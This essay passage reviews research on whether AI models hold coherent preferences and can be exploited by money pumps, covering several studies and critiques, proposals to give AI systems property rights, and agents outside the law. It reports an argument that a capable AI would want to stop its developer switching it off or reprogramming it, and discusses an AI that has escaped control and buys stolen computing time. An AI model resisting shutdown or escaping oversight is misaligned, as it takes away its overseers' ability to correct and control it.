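These models only had to state a preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whichever task they picked. When the tasks were answering Quora questions, cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Some of the weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position. Leaving them out weakened the correlation to −0.60, and to −0.25 for professional tasks, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This seems right for exploitation, since a seller can profit from a cycle whether or not it comes from position bias.

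They also found preferences that developers are unlikely to have chosen. Models tended to pick the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, more so than with creative work of the same length. More capable models did this more. Customers want AI to do tedious work, so commercial selection has apparently not removed this preference so far.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a tidy ranking of fixed options shows much. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. One series might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

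| | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure, and many dips would be too slight for a trader to exploit. Ajayi and colleagues suggest developers could use the test as a reward in training. That would push models toward coherence without anybody losing money, so no refund rule could weaken the pressure.

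*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether a model that fails repeatedly fails in the same way each time. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that answers 90 twice has a consistent error, which statisticians call bias. A model that answers 90 and then 110 is right on average, so its error is all variance. The average squared error is 100 in both cases. "Error-incoherence" is the share of that error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

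Error-incoherence rose the longer models spent reasoning or acting, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Within one model family, it fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Averaging many attempts at the same question reduced it, but an agent can't do this once it has spent the money.

The blogger RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a model that is almost never wrong is highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. He also reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models are at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would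 be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

Two other critiques question the measure or the experiments behind it. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Answers would then be more scattered after longer reasoning because of the questions, regardless of the model. The critique *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

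An agent with lower error-incoherence can be easier to exploit with a money pump. One that makes the same three losing swaps every time has zero error-incoherence and is very easy to exploit. An agent whose choices vary unpredictably is harder to exploit, though it may waste more effort on a long task.

| Study | What counts as coherent | What happens as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Stated choices don't form cycles | Cycles become much rarer |
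| Wang and colleagues | Choices of tasks to perform don't form cycles | Cycles become rarer, less clearly for professional tasks |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Improving an option never makes it less popular | No steady gain with size, but reasoning helps |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated errors resemble one another | Depends on the task |

Coherence can also vary by subject within one model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* estimates how many separate rankings are needed to explain a model's choices. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to explain its answers to moral dilemmas, but about three were needed to explain its preferences among jokes. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two for the dilemmas and one for the jokes.

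The tests for preference cycles are the most relevant to money pumps, and they suggest that more capable models have fewer cycles to exploit. They don't show that exploitation caused the improvement. No model in these studies had lost money because of cyclic preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues describe coherent values as emerging without anyone designing them. If coherence is mainly a by-product of making models more capable, protecting agents from losses would do little to prevent coherence. But the studies compare finished models from different developers, so they can't separate the effect of capability from that of particular training methods.

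### AI systems with property of their own

Some scholars want AI systems to hold property and make contracts in their own right. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future systems at least as capable as people. Today an AI is its developer's property, and courts won't enforce a contract it makes. Salib and Goldstein argue that these rules would trap people and a capable AI with different goals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. The developer would want to switch off or reprogram the AI, and the AI would want to prevent that.

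One proposed remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as companies can. An AI might sell the cure for a disease in return for computing power. A series of small, profitable deals would give both humans and AIs something to lose by fighting.

The rights Salib and Goldstein propose could make AI coherent, though that isn't why they propose them. An AI that could sue would have a remedy against a seller who lied to it, but not against the dean in the professor's case, who offered three honest swaps. If the law treated it like a company, it would probably also lack a consumer's right to withdraw. Such an AI would have some protection from ordinary exploitation but almost none from a money pump, and it would pay for every cycle out of its own account. It would therefore face more pressure toward coherence than a human shopper or a present-day assistant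 does.

The result depends on the details of the rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behavior. This ownership would be inalienable, so the AI couldn't sell either one. Like a pension that its owner can't borrow against, these assets would survive any number of bad trades, so an inconsistent AI could never lose everything.

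The paper leaves open how to count AI systems that can be copied, which also matters for market selection. If one copy goes bankrupt and somebody starts another from the same weights with new money, the same inconsistent preferences remain in the market.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, as a way to count AI systems. An A-corp is a legal entity that humans own and that can hold property, make contracts and go to court. They expect A-corps to be coherent and to respond rationally to liability. If so, an institution could supply the coherence that its members lack. The AI systems running an A-corp would share one budget and would have reason to exclude any that wasted it. But a shared budget does not guarantee coherence, because company boards also share one and their majority votes can still favor A over B, B over C,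 and C over A.

None of this is close to becoming law, and many people oppose it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) mentions moves to deny AI systems legal personhood. One is a declaration from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risks, which calls for a ban.

### Agents outside the law

An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would have no protection. If it paid for stolen computing time and received nothing, it couldn't realistically complain to a bank. Anyone who discovered circular preferences in it could exploit them freely, as in Goldstein's suggestion about hostile AI systems. The same is true to a lesser degree of agents that criminals run, since their owners won't go to court.

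Coherence pressure would therefore be strongest on the systems that people control least, but it might not have much time to act. Selection requires many such systems, with the inconsistent ones running out of resources first. A single escaped system would have to find and remove its own inconsistencies. Until it did, it would be about as coherent as training had left it, so the pressures on ordinary commercial models would also affect how coherent an escaped system was.

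### What human inconsistency can predict

People can be inconsistent and still do useful work and stay solvent, which is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI must be fully coherent. But people have the support of courts, refunds and wages. If these institutions explain part of people's success, that success is weaker evidence about how an agent would fare without them, or about an agent whose developer could remove a fault from a million copies at once.

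Institutions can't be the only thing that keeps inconsistent people from ruin. Cooling-off periods and compulsory bank refunds are recent, and older protections such as fraud law didn't cover trades made without deception. If modern rules were the only protection, money pumps should have been a familiar danger before those rules existed. Competition, simple habits and a shortage of exploiters probably provided much of the protection. AI agents could also have competition and simple rules, but exploiters may not be scarce.

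Bales cites research suggesting that many other animals come closer than humans to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory. Animals have no consumer law, so this would fit the idea that protection lets people stay inconsistent. Another explanation Bales suggests is that more intelligent creatures notice more differences between their options, which gives them more and finer preferences to keep consistent. If so, a very capable AI might be inconsistent with or without protection. The falling rate of preference cycles in language models suggests otherwise, although those tests cover a few hundred outcomes that researchers chose, far fewer than an agent would meet in an open market.
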